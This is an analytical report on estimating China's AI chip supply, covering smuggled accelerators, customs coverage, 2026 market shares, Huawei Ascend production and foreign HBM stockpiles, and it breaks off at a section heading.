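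Epoch AI then takes a weighted average of random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the model based on known cases. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, the median is closer to the reseller figure because both models include a small chance of very high totals.

For example, suppose two models each give 300, 500 or 900 with equal probability. Both have a median of 500, but if an analyst averages one number from each, the nine possible averages have a median of 600.

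Averaging also narrows the range, so the combined minimum of 290,000 is higher than either model's minimum. This would be justified if the two models made unrelated errors, since those errors would often offset each other. But five of the cases appear in the evidence for both models, and the chips in the Financial Times report may overlap with those in the Supermicro case. The uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

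### How independent the three estimates are

CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI have each published an estimate of smuggling into China. Grunewald and Fist's CNAS estimate covers 2024. ChinaTalk uses it for that year and adds its own simulation for 2025. The table shows the medians from Epoch AI's comparison.

| Period | CNAS or ChinaTalk, chips | Epoch AI, chips | CNAS or ChinaTalk, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
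|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The rows don't add up exactly, partly because the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians. In its total of 452,000, ChinaTalk counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as one H100, while Epoch AI assumes that about a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were weaker A100s.

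Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher than the others in number of chips but 47 percent higher in computing power. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which chip models smugglers brought in. Epoch AI thinks about half of the 2025 chips were B200s or B300s, each of which counts as more than two H100s.

The three estimates share much of their evidence, so their similar numbers are not fully independent confirmation. ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI's reseller model uses the CNAS ranges. All three also rely on a small number of newspaper investigations. The Supermicro indictment accounts for half of Epoch AI's case total, and it raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. If prosecutors overstated the scale of the alleged scheme, both estimates would fall.

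ChinaTalk also estimated all the computing power available to China, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The result, roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, is almost the same as the total from counting chips. The two analysts worked independently, so this agreement is better evidence than the agreement on smuggling. But smuggled chips make up only about a sixth of that total, so the smuggling estimate could be off by a factor of two without making the totals clearly disagree.

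Past forecasts are another reason for caution. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) forecast that a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, with a 50 percent chance of more than 12,500 in 2024. Its authors' later median estimate for that year was about 140,000, 11 times as many.

The later model may also have given too much weight to small smugglers. Grunewald and Fist considered two routes for 2024, one through many small shell companies and the other through a few cloud companies that bought in bulk and sent on part of their stock. They gave a 75 percent chance that small companies were the only major route. The alleged Supermicro scheme, in which one company bought $2.5 billion of servers, looks more like the bulk route.

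### Adding smuggled chips to a customs count

An analyst who adds an estimate of smuggled chips to China's import figures may count some chips twice. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, according to Epoch AI, so the import figures may already include some smuggled chips. Suppose an analyst estimates from the import figures that China imported 100,000 accelerators, and smugglers brought in 40,000. If the import figures already include 10,000 of the smuggled chips, the total is 130,000 rather than 140,000.

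ChinaTalk mostly avoids this problem by estimating lawful purchases from suppliers' sales instead of Chinese imports. It can add smuggled chips in full as long as the sales figures exclude chips sold to buyers in other countries. An analyst comparing several countries should also subtract the smuggled chips from the total for the country where they were last accurately recorded.

Customs totals can still set limits on the estimate. If a transit country imported only 50,000 accelerators, smugglers can't have sent 100,000 through it, provided the imports were properly declared. An unusual rise in a country's imports can also show investigators where to look. But for Malaysia, Juniewicz found only that trade data are consistent with $3 billion of smuggled chips, and a boom in local data centers could produce the same import totals.

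A direct measurement would require checking where individual chips are. In its 2023 paper, CNAS proposed a registry of exported chips and inspections of a random sample. The number of inspections needed to find at least one missing chip is:

inspections = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − share missing)

If smugglers had taken 10,000 out of 1 million chips, 229 inspections would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors could also estimate the share of missing chips from a larger sample. If 30 out of 1,000 randomly chosen chips were missing, the true share would probably be between 2 and 4 percent, a much narrower range than Epoch AI's. A missing chip could be broken, lost or in a country other than China, so inspectors would still have to find out what happened to it. They would also have to check that the chips they were shown were genuine, given the alleged replicas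 in the Supermicro case.

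## Measuring the share of chips that never cross the border

A smuggled chip still crosses a border, where a more careful customs officer might have recorded it. An accelerator made in China and installed in a Chinese data center never passes a customs officer at all. Coverage is the share of accelerators that do arrive from abroad:

coverage = accelerators that entered as finished chips, boards or servers ÷ all accelerators the country acquired

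If a country imports 400,000 accelerators and makes 600,000, coverage is 40 percent. Smuggled chips count as imports here, so coverage is the largest share of the country's chips that complete and accurate customs records could show.

Coverage can be measured for a country's whole stock of chips or for the chips it acquired in one period. By ChinaTalk's count, about half of the computing power inside China came from abroad, either legally or through smuggling. Coverage is lower for recent acquisitions, because the stock still includes chips from years when China imported nearly everything.

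### Coverage in the first half of 2026

The best recent figures come from IDC, a market research firm, in a report that Reuters obtained. 劉 (2026), in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, gives a detailed account of them. Suppliers shipped about 2.008 million accelerators in China between January and June 2026. IDC's shares give these approximate numbers:

| Supplier | Share | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
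| Nvidia | 34 percent | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28 percent | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7 percent | 141,000 |
| Cambricon | 5 percent | 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4 percent | 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3 percent | 60,000 |
| All others | 19 percent | 377,000 |

TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the same shares and totals for Nvidia and Huawei. Both articles repeat one Reuters story about one IDC report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

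Nvidia's chips come from abroad, so coverage was at least 34 percent. The upper limit depends on AMD, the other large foreign supplier, whose chips are included in the last row. IDC counted 991,000 GPUs, of which Nvidia didn't make 313,000. If AMD had made all of those, coverage would be 49 percent, but that is very unlikely because Hygon and several other Chinese companies make GPUs too.

AMD had 4 percent of the market in 2025. With the same share in early 2026, it would have shipped about 80,000 accelerators, bringing imports to 758,000 and coverage to 38 percent.

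The other 1.016 million accelerators were non-GPU chips with more specialized designs, often for running trained models. Four Chinese companies (Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon) made 95 percent of them. Even if the other 5 percent all came from abroad, coverage would rise by only 2.5 percentage points.

IDC's numbers are not fully consistent. Ninety-five percent of the non-GPU chips is about 965,000, but the four companies' combined market shares correspond to only about 893,000 chips. Rounding explains less than half of the gap, so a coverage figure calculated from these data could be off by a few percentage points.

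Coverage has fallen quickly. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reports IDC's figures for all of 2025: 2.2 million accelerators from Nvidia, 160,000 from AMD and 1.65 million from Chinese companies. These figures give 59 percent coverage.

The growth rates in the later report make it possible to split 2025 into halves. Nvidia's 678,000 was a 44 percent drop, so it shipped about 1.21 million in the first half of 2025, when the whole market was about 1.9 million. Subtracting those from the annual totals gives the second half:

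| Period | Nvidia | All suppliers | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 1.21 million | 1.90 million | 64 percent |
| July–December 2025 | 0.99 million | 2.11 million | 47 percent |
| January–June 2026 | 0.68 million | 2.01 million | 34 percent |

The split assumes that both IDC reports count the same kinds of products. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls. An analyst with perfect customs data would have missed about one accelerator in twenty then, and would miss about three in five now.

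Customs data cannot give the total number of chips. Dividing the 758,000 imported chips by the coverage of 38 percent gives 2 million, but the calculation is circular, because someone had to know the total to work out the 38 percent.

### Which Nvidia chips IDC counted

*英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that IDC did not say which products make up Nvidia's 34 percent share of China's data center AI chip market, or whether they include restricted chips such as the B200 and B300. The product mix affects the estimate of computing power much more than it affects coverage.

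Nvidia's sales history rules out the simplest explanation, that the chips were all licensed H20s and H200s. Nvidia stopped selling the H20 in China in April 2025. In late August, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that some Chinese customers had received licenses but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them, according to Fortune (2025). Yet IDC's figures imply that about a million Nvidia accelerators reached Chinese buyers in the second half of that year.

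H200s also make up few of the 2026 chips. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that H200s for China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in its second fiscal quarter. Grunewald's estimate of about 40,000 H200s entering under license would be 6 percent of IDC's 678,000.

That leaves H20s that distributors still had in stock, weaker cards that comply with US rules, and smuggled chips. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, says China has two routes to Nvidia computing power, compliant cards and rental abroad. Compliant cards are probably a large part of IDC's total. But Downing also reports that black-market prices for B300 racks have reached $2.8 million, so people are still buying restricted chips, and IDC may have counted some of them.

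If IDC left out smuggled chips, counting them raises coverage slightly, from 38 to 42 percent. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 was 280,000 smuggled chips, an average of 140,000 per half-year. The 42 percent figure comes from adding 140,000 to both imports and the total for early 2026.

### Coverage by computing power

Coverage in H100-equivalents also depends on how powerful the imported and domestic chips are. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, or 0.59 H100s per chip. Other Chinese companies' chips are probably weaker on average, so 0.5 is a reasonable assumption for the average Chinese accelerator. The 1.25 million accelerators that Chinese companies shipped in the first half of 2026 would then equal 625,000 H100s.

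Nobody has published the mix of Nvidia models, so the next table compares four possible mixes. Each assumes 758,000 imported chips and treats AMD's chips as equal to Nvidia's.

| Imported chips | H100-equivalents imported | Coverage by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| All about as powerful as the H20 | 114,000 | 15 percent |
| 40,000 H200s, the rest like the H20 | 148,000 | 19 percent |
| One in ten a B200, the rest like the H20 | 277,000 | 31 percent |
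| All as powerful as the H200 | 758,000 | 55 percent |

By number of chips, coverage is 38 percent in every row. Coverage by computing power is the same only if imported and domestic chips are equally powerful on average. An H20 does about 15 percent as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so in a market with many H20s, imports make up a larger share of the chips than of the computing power.

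The last row is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's tiny H200 revenue. The second and third rows are more plausible, and they would put coverage by computing power at roughly 20 to 30 percent. In the third row, about 76,000 smuggled B200s would supply more computing power than the other 682,000 imported chips combined.

The difference between the two measures was probably reversed before the controls, because Nvidia could sell its best chips in China. The controls limited the performance of chips sold to China, which reduced the share of the country's computing power that passes through customs even when the number of imported chips stayed high.

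Measuring memory speed instead of arithmetic would raise coverage again. The H20 moves about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Epoch AI gives speeds of 1.6 to 4 terabytes per second for the Ascend chips it expects in 2026, and the mix it expects averages about 2.6. If all imports were H20s and all Chinese chips matched that average, imports would supply about 48 percent of total memory speed but only 15 percent of the arithmetic.

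### Why other market shares disagree

*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce, another market research firm, puts foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market at 34 percent in 2025 and forecasts 21 percent for 2026. IDC's figure for 2025 is much higher, at 59 percent.

The two firms may be counting different products. If TrendForce used IDC's figure of 1.65 million accelerators shipped by Chinese companies in 2025, a foreign share of 34 percent would mean only about 850,000 imported ones, compared with IDC's 2.36 million. TrendForce could be leaving out weaker cards that buyers use for graphics or small models, which could explain much of that gap. Its shares could also refer to servers or their value instead of individual chips.

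ServerNews reports that Eric Xu, who runs Huawei, said in September 2026 that Ascends were outselling Nvidia's chips in China. Huawei acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. IDC estimates that Nvidia sold about 106,000 more chips, but its figures end in June, and Xu could also be right if he meant revenue rather than units.

These figures all show foreign suppliers losing market share, so the decline is well established, but the size of their remaining share is much less certain. An analyst who used TrendForce's figure for 2025 would conclude that customs records missed two-thirds of China's new accelerators instead of two-fifths.

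Market share is also a poor guide to which chips train the most advanced models. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips hold more than half the market, but Nvidia still leads in this training. A customs count that covers a minority of the chips may therefore still include most of those used for it.

### Estimates of Huawei's production

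Since customs data can't supply domestic production, analysts estimate it from market surveys or from the parts Huawei could obtain. The main figures for Ascends are close together:

| Year | SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | | |
| 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 | 812,000 |
| 2026 | | 1.5 million | 572,000 (January–June) |

The SemiAnalysis figures are from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They estimate how many compute dies Huawei got from TSMC and from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, then check whether Huawei had enough HBM to turn those dies into chips. They estimate that SMIC alone would make enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, an older model with one compute die, but Huawei did not have enough memory in 2025 to use all its dies.

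Their figure for 2025 was partly a forecast, since they published it in September. They also rejected a reported figure of 200,000 Ascends as far too low. Choosing between the two estimates would change China's total more than most of the adjustments an analyst makes to customs data.

Epoch AI builds its estimate for 2026 from the memory available for each model:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, which probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory than HBM
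- 430,000 of the 910C
- 320,000 of the 950DT, a version of the 950 with faster memory

Epoch AI counts each 950 as about half an H100 and each 910C as about 0.8. The newer 950 scores lower partly because Huawei shrank its two compute dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters each, probably so that fewer would have defects. If all 1.5 million chips Huawei made were 950s, they would supply about 760,000 H100-equivalents instead of 880,000.

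The estimates for 2025 agree, but two of them share data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both start from a stockpile of 13 million foreign HBM stacks, and Epoch AI also takes its figures for Chinese memory production from SemiAnalysis. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about the memory, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. IDC counts shipments instead of parts, so its figure of 812,000 supports the total better, though its analysts could have read the SemiAnalysis figure months before their own report reached Reuters.

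Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 matches the number of Ascends that Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. But half of Epoch AI's total is the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly plans to ship, so both numbers depend on Huawei's own plans. The other half, which is based on HBM supply, is more independent. It also fits the forecast by Patel and colleagues that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. That forecast assumed Huawei would not rely on slower memory.

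IDC's half-year figure implies that Huawei would have to ship about 928,000 Ascends between July and December to reach 1.5 million, 62 percent more than in the previous six months. An increase that large is possible because the 950DT goes on sale only late in the year. But shipments grew much less in the first half of 2026, from about 500,000 in the second half of 2025. Production could still reach 1.5 million if shipments fell short, because some chips finished in December may not reach buyers until January.

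Exports have barely affected the count so far. ServerNews reports that Huawei supplies a limited number of foreign customers but cannot meet demand even in China, so nearly all Ascend chips should still be there.

### Imported dies inside Chinese chips

A Chinese accelerator can contain imported parts. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company.

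Dividing $500 million by 2.9 million gives about $172 a die. The true price was higher if the $500 million doesn't cover dies that came through other intermediaries. Even at twice that price, a die would cost about as much as an ordinary computer processor.

Those dies could have been enough for every Ascend Huawei made in 2024 and 2025. By the SemiAnalysis figures, the 2025 chips needed about 1.46 million dies, since 653,000 of them were 910Cs with two dies each. The 2024 chips were mostly 910Bs and needed between 507,000 and 760,000. The total is 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, or up to 2.8 million if a fifth were lost in packaging. SMIC was also supplying dies in those years, so some Ascends had Chinese silicon and some TSMC dies were left over. A teardown of the 910C found a compute die from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

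Hardly any of this would show up in customs statistics. China imported $362 billion of chips in the first seven months of 2026, a rate at which $500 million is about seven hours of imports. The dies would probably fall under the same code as phone and laptop processors, where their price would look normal.

Even an analyst who found the $500 million would get the wrong number of chips from it. At the H20's price of $12,000, it would buy about 42,000 accelerators, but the dies were enough for 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses, about 35 times as many. If a fifth were lost in packaging and there were enough memory for the rest, the remaining chips would supply about 900,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies lawfully bought only about half that much computing power from foreign suppliers, for many billions of dollars.

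All these Ascends count as domestic production, which makes China look more self-sufficient than it was. Both the dies and the memory in an Ascend from 2025 might have come from foreign factories, yet the chip lowers coverage as much as one made entirely in China.

The 38 percent estimate could also be too low. It treats every Chinese-branded accelerator as domestic because market reports list the brand, but coverage depends on where the final packaging took place, and a Chinese company can have a chip made and packaged abroad. If one in ten of the Chinese-branded accelerators in early 2026 were imported as finished chips, coverage would be 44 percent.

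### From servers to dies, memory and tools

A country that replaces an import with its own product usually still imports something needed to make it. Economists call this replacement import substitution, and writers on China's chip industry often call it indigenization. For accelerators, it moves the useful customs evidence to earlier stages of the supply chain. While China bought Nvidia servers, an analyst could look for servers in the trade data. Once Huawei was packaging its own chips around TSMC dies, the evidence moved to dies and memory. After SMIC took over the dies, memory was the main import left. If China made both the chip and its memory, the only remaining imports would be the tools used to make them.

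The value at the border changes with every step. Here is what 100,000 accelerators would add to China's recorded imports, ignoring losses in packaging:

| What China imports | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Finished H20s | 100,000 at $12,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Compute dies for Ascend 910Cs | 200,000 at $172 | $34 million |
| HBM for Ascend 910Cs | 800,000 stacks at $240 | $192 million |
| Tools for making dies and memory | No fixed number per chip | Depends on how long the tools run |

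The memory price is based on Epoch AI's assumption of $15 per gigabyte for smuggled HBM, with 16 gigabytes in each stack. The memory is worth more than five times as much as the dies, so it is easier to find in trade data, but it would still add less than a sixth of the value that finished H20s would.

The link between an import and the number of AI chips also gets weaker the further the import is from a finished server. A server's model name usually gives the exact number of accelerators inside, but two compute dies can make one 910C or two 910Bs, and the same HBM stacks can go to Huawei or to one of its Chinese rivals. A chipmaking tool can make phone processors one month and Ascend dies the next. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC has used most of its advanced capacity for other chips, partly because small phone processors are less affected by defects.

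Domestic production also makes it harder to tell from trade data when a country added chips. An imported server can be running within weeks of arriving, so a year's imports are a fair guide to the chips added that year. But Huawei was still using dies and memory it bought in 2024 during 2025, and imported chipmaking tools can run for many years. Trade data from early 2026 could show few imports of accelerators, their parts or the tools to make them, even while Chinese factories were producing more accelerators than ever.

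In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026, about a third of Huawei's Ascend chips contain foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from stockpiles or smugglers, and the rest use memory that Chinese companies could supply. An estimate based on foreign HBM therefore has to add an estimate of the Ascends made without it, much as a customs count of finished accelerators has to add one of domestic production.

### Why total chip imports can rise as accelerator imports fall

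China's total chip imports rose by 58 percent, or about $133 billion, in the first seven months of 2026, while Nvidia's shipments there fell by 44 percent in the first six. Total imports could rise despite this drop because accelerators are a small part of them. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer accelerators than a year earlier. At $12,000 each, that drop would be worth $6.4 billion, or about 5 percent of the increase in total imports. At $25,000 each, it would still be only 10 percent.

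Some of the drop would not show up in the chip total, because accelerators inside servers or on boards fall under the customs codes for computers. If China had imported half as many AI servers, the published figure for chips would have stayed the same.

Higher prices can raise the value of a country's chip imports even if it buys no extra chips. Suppose a country imports $12 billion of loose accelerators, $80 billion of memory and $150 billion of other chips. The next year it halves its accelerator imports, buys the same amount of memory at prices 75 percent higher, and changes nothing else. The total value of its chip imports rises 22 percent, from $242 billion to $296 billion.

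Making accelerators at home can increase imports of other chips. An Ascend needs processors, networking chips and ordinary memory to work. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes both Huawei's data center processors and the switches that connect the 384 Ascends in its CloudMatrix system, and that shell companies order the switches. If so, each CloudMatrix that replaces imported Nvidia servers reduces China's imports of accelerators but adds to its imports of processors and switches.

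## Estimating domestic output from memory imports

HBM is the most useful imported part for estimating how many accelerators China can make. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States account for 97 percent of the world's HBM wafers, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026). Until recently Chinese factories made very little HBM, so nearly every stack in an Ascend came from abroad, mostly from Korea.

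Each accelerator model also takes a fixed number of stacks, so a simple formula turns memory into chips:

chips = stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

Packaging yield is the share of finished packages that work. The formula assumes that the memory in a failed package is lost. Huawei's Ascend 910B has four memory stacks and the 910C has eight, so a million stacks at an 80 percent yield would make 200,000 910Bs or 100,000 910Cs.

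### Finding HBM in Korean export data

HBM falls under HS 8542.32, the code for memory chips, which also covers ordinary laptop memory. Korea subdivides this code, and the tariff lookup site Treayo lists both units and kilograms as official measures for one subdivision. Exporters may therefore have to declare a count and a weight as well as a value.

Analysts track HBM exports using Korea's figures for multi-chip packages, which combine several dies. The category also includes memory for phones, as KED Global's *SK Hynix’s HBM exports plummet, now susceptible to seasonal demand* (2025) explains, so analysts look at where the packages come from and where they go. The data service KED Aicel attributes exports from Icheon and Cheongju to SK Hynix, and those from five other cities to Samsung. Packages bound for Taiwan are probably HBM, because TSMC joins HBM to Nvidia's processors there.

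In January 2025, the two cities where SK Hynix has its chip plants exported $1.29 billion of multi-chip packages, about twice as much as a year earlier. Korea as a whole sent $994 million of multi-chip packages to Taiwan that month.

Even without the narrower category, a sudden change in exports to one destination can reveal HBM shipments. The Korea Times' *Korea's memory chip exports to Taiwan up 225% in H1* (2024) reports that Korea sold Taiwan $4.26 billion of memory chips of all kinds in the first half of 2024, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Korea's total memory exports rose by 89 percent. If exports to Taiwan had grown at that rate, they would have been about $2.5 billion, so the overall growth doesn't explain roughly $1.8 billion of them. A Korean trade researcher attributed the increase to SK Hynix supplying TSMC.

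The same reasoning works badly for China, which assembles phones as well as accelerators. A multi-chip package going from Korea to China could be for either, and a rise in exports could mean more phones, more Ascend accelerators or higher prices.

Memory shipments can also change destination for ordinary business reasons. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook* (2026), a monthly set of trade charts, connects the growth in Korea's memory exports to Malaysia with Intel's packaging plant there. DIGITIMES, a technology news outlet, citing the same series, reports a sharp shift in HBM shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia. An analyst looking for diverted memory might find that shift suspicious, but Intel's plant could explain it.

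### Record values without more memory

Memory prices rose so fast in 2026 that export values became a poor guide to quantity. The combined memory exports of Korea, China and Taiwan reached a record value in April, but their weight was about the same as a year earlier. SemiAnalysis concludes that prices, not volumes, caused most of the increase. It also estimates figures for individual producers from exports near their factories:

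| Exports in April 2026 | Change in value | Change in units |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory | +776 percent | +39 percent |
| SK Hynix's factory in Wuxi, China | +303 percent | −4 percent |

An analyst who divided the value of CXMT's exports by the previous year's prices would report nearly nine times as many chips as the year before, when the true increase was 39 percent. For the Wuxi factory, the same mistake would make a small fall look like a fourfold rise.

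The value of Korea's HBM exports rose by 187 percent, a smaller increase than for its other memory exports. If HBM prices had doubled over the year, the quantity exported would have grown by less than 50 percent.

Weight avoids the problem of prices, but it doesn't measure how much memory each package holds. Eight memory dies make a 16-gigabyte stack in the older HBM2E generation and a 24-gigabyte stack in newer ones, and the two probably weigh about the same. An accelerator also needs a particular generation of memory, so the best record would be a count of stacks by generation, which Korea's published totals for multi-chip packages don't provide.

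### Epoch AI's stack budget

The most detailed estimate from memory avoids trade values altogether. Epoch AI starts with the roughly 13 million foreign HBM stacks that Chinese companies obtained before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024, and works out how many Huawei had left for 2026. It describes the chips in gigabytes, but each stack holds 16, so the whole calculation can be done in stacks:

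| Step | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Stacks in China | 13 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80 percent | 10.4 million |
| In 300,000 working 910Bs, at four each | 1.2 million |
| In 610,000 working 910Cs, at eight each | 4.88 million |
| Total used for those chips, at 80 percent packaging yield | 7.6 million |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 million |

At the same yield, 2.8 million stacks would make about 280,000 more 910Cs.

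That result is much less certain than the total it comes from. Huawei's 10.4 million stacks are enough for working chips that use 8.32 million stacks, and the chips it had already made account for 6.08 million of those. That leaves only 2.24 million, so small errors in the larger numbers change it a lot. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | More 910Cs Huawei could make |
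|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figures | 280,000 |
| 11.4 million stacks instead of 13 million | 152,000 |
| Huawei received 70 percent | 150,000 |
| Huawei received 90 percent | 410,000 |
| Packaging yield of 70 percent | 150,000 |
| Packaging yield of 90 percent | 410,000 |
| Huawei had already made 653,000 910Cs | 237,000 |
| All Ascends from 2024 and 2025 used the stockpile | 57,500 |

Raising or lowering the stockpile, Huawei's share or the yield by a tenth changes the estimate by about 104,000 chips, or 37 percent. Huawei could make about 36,000 more 910Cs if both the share and the yield were 70 percent, and about 556,000 more if both were 90 percent.

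These alternatives are all plausible. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung alone supplied the 11.4 million stacks, and Grunewald and Akula use a packaging yield of 70 percent in their forecast. The 653,000 figure is SemiAnalysis's estimate of 910C shipments in 2025.

The last row matters most. Epoch AI subtracts only the stacks in chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, which is correct if all 13 million stacks were still in storage when that production began. But Patel and colleagues say China had procured 13 million, so some may have gone into earlier chips. By their production figures, the Ascends from 2024 and 2025 contained about 7.9 million working stacks, assuming every chip except the 910C had four. That would have left Huawei with very few stacks.

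By Epoch AI's count, Huawei had already used 7.6 million stacks, so it must have received at least 58 percent of the stockpile if the other figures are right. If its share was lower, it had another source of memory or made fewer chips than estimated.

Huawei's share matters less for China's total, because other Chinese companies could use the remaining 2.6 million stacks. Those stacks would make about 260,000 accelerators with eight stacks each or 520,000 with four, which an estimate based only on Huawei would leave out.

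### Where the 13 million figure comes from

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) gave the stockpile figure in April in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. They named Samsung as the main supplier but cited no trade records, and the figure doesn't come from any published customs calculation. In September, Patel and colleagues added that Samsung had shipped 7 million of its 11.4 million stacks in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. They credit their charts to SemiAnalysis itself.

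A breakdown this detailed, by supplier and month, probably came at least partly from company or industry contacts. SemiAnalysis tracks Korean HBM exports, so it may also have used customs data, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

Grunewald and Akula also arrive at 13 million, by adding 6 million stacks that Huawei and Baidu had bought from Samsung to the 7 million from the final month. Their estimate is probably not independent, since the total and its conversion to 1.6 million 910Cs both match the earlier SemiAnalysis figures. The two accounts differ on where the first 6 million stacks came from. If Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks in all, only 4.4 million of the first 6 million came directly from Samsung, and the other 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes.

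Korean data from January 2025 are consistent with a last-minute rush. KED Aicel found that exports of multi-chip packages from Samsung's cities fell by 62.3 percent from December, when Samsung could still sell to China. Exports from SK Hynix's cities fell by only 29.8 percent.

An estimate of Samsung's output supports the same conclusion. Chiang and Strom (2025), in *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025*, report that industry observers put Samsung's HBM supply at just over 2 billion gigabytes in the fourth quarter of 2024 and about 1 billion in the first quarter of 2025. The unit should almost certainly be gigabits. Two billion gigabytes would fill 125 million 16-gigabyte stacks, enough for more than 15 million eight-stack accelerators in three months, while Nvidia sold about 4.5 million accelerators in all of 2025. If the unit is gigabits, the expected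 drop in supply equals about 7.8 million stacks, close to the 7 million that Samsung reportedly rushed to China.

The match could be partly a coincidence. Samsung blamed export restrictions for its lower sales, but also said customers were waiting for improved products. Analysts quoted by KED Global thought demand for HBM had become seasonal.

A better test would be to look for the shipments themselves. Grunewald and Akula value the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion, so Korea's detailed export data for December 2024 should show an increase of at least that size in multi-chip packages. The analyst would have to look beyond direct exports to China. Korea's exports to Taiwan fell by about $1.04 billion in January, while SK Hynix's exports to all countries fell by only about $550 million. Unless SK Hynix sent more elsewhere, another company, most likely Samsung, accounted for the rest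 of the drop in exports to Taiwan. Some of the memory Samsung sent to Taiwan in December may have been for chips packaged there, and some may have continued to China.

### The allegation about CoAsia and Faraday

HBM may also have reached China after the controls began. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues alleged that CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung's HBM in Greater China, and Faraday, a chip-design services company, had found a way around the rules. By their account, CoAsia sold HBM2E stacks to Faraday, a packaging company attached them to a cheap processor die, and Faraday shipped the result to China, where buyers could melt the solder and remove the memory.

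The controls covered HBM as separate stacks but allowed finished chips below certain performance limits. Patel and colleagues therefore considered the shipments technically legal, although they thought the packages were made only to get the memory into China. Epoch AI calls the alleged trade smuggling, describes both companies as Samsung distributors, and includes no reply from either.

If the allegation is true, a search for memory shipped from Korea to China would miss this memory. Korea would record it as an export to Taiwan, as it does with the stacks that TSMC puts into Nvidia's chips. The combined package would normally leave Taiwan under the processor code, 8542.31.

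Epoch AI estimates the volume from the companies' monthly revenue. It treats sales above their usual level as HBM for China, converts them to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the memory. By this method, smuggled HBM went into about 150,000 910Cs in 2025. Huawei therefore had enough stockpiled memory left to make 150,000 more in 2026, raising that year's total for the 910C from 280,000 to 430,000. Memory smuggled in 2026 also goes into 80,000 of the newer 950DT.

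These chip estimates rest on fairly small amounts of revenue. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, the 150,000 910Cs imply about $450 million of extra sales and the 80,000 950DTs about $180 million. If memory sold for $30 per gigabyte instead of $15, the same sales would supply only half as many chips. Epoch AI calls $15 "very conservative" in another calculation, where a low price avoids overstating the cost of a huge smuggling operation, but here a low price increases the estimated amount of memory. Memory prices also soared in 2026, so a distributor's revenue could have risen that year without any extra sales to China.

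Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the flow through the two companies had stopped and the companies' revenues were back to normal, though other smugglers might still be active. But Epoch AI still includes a flow for 2026. It also assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, which the 950DT needs, whereas the original allegation was about the older HBM2E. HBM2E stacks could have gone into 910Cs but not 950DTs.

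Epoch AI calls its estimate "highly speculative" and says readers should treat it as a scenario. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and 230,000 of those depend on the alleged memory shipments, either directly or because the shipments let Huawei save stockpiled memory. Leaving the shipments out would lower the forecast by 15 percent.

### Ascends that need no foreign HBM

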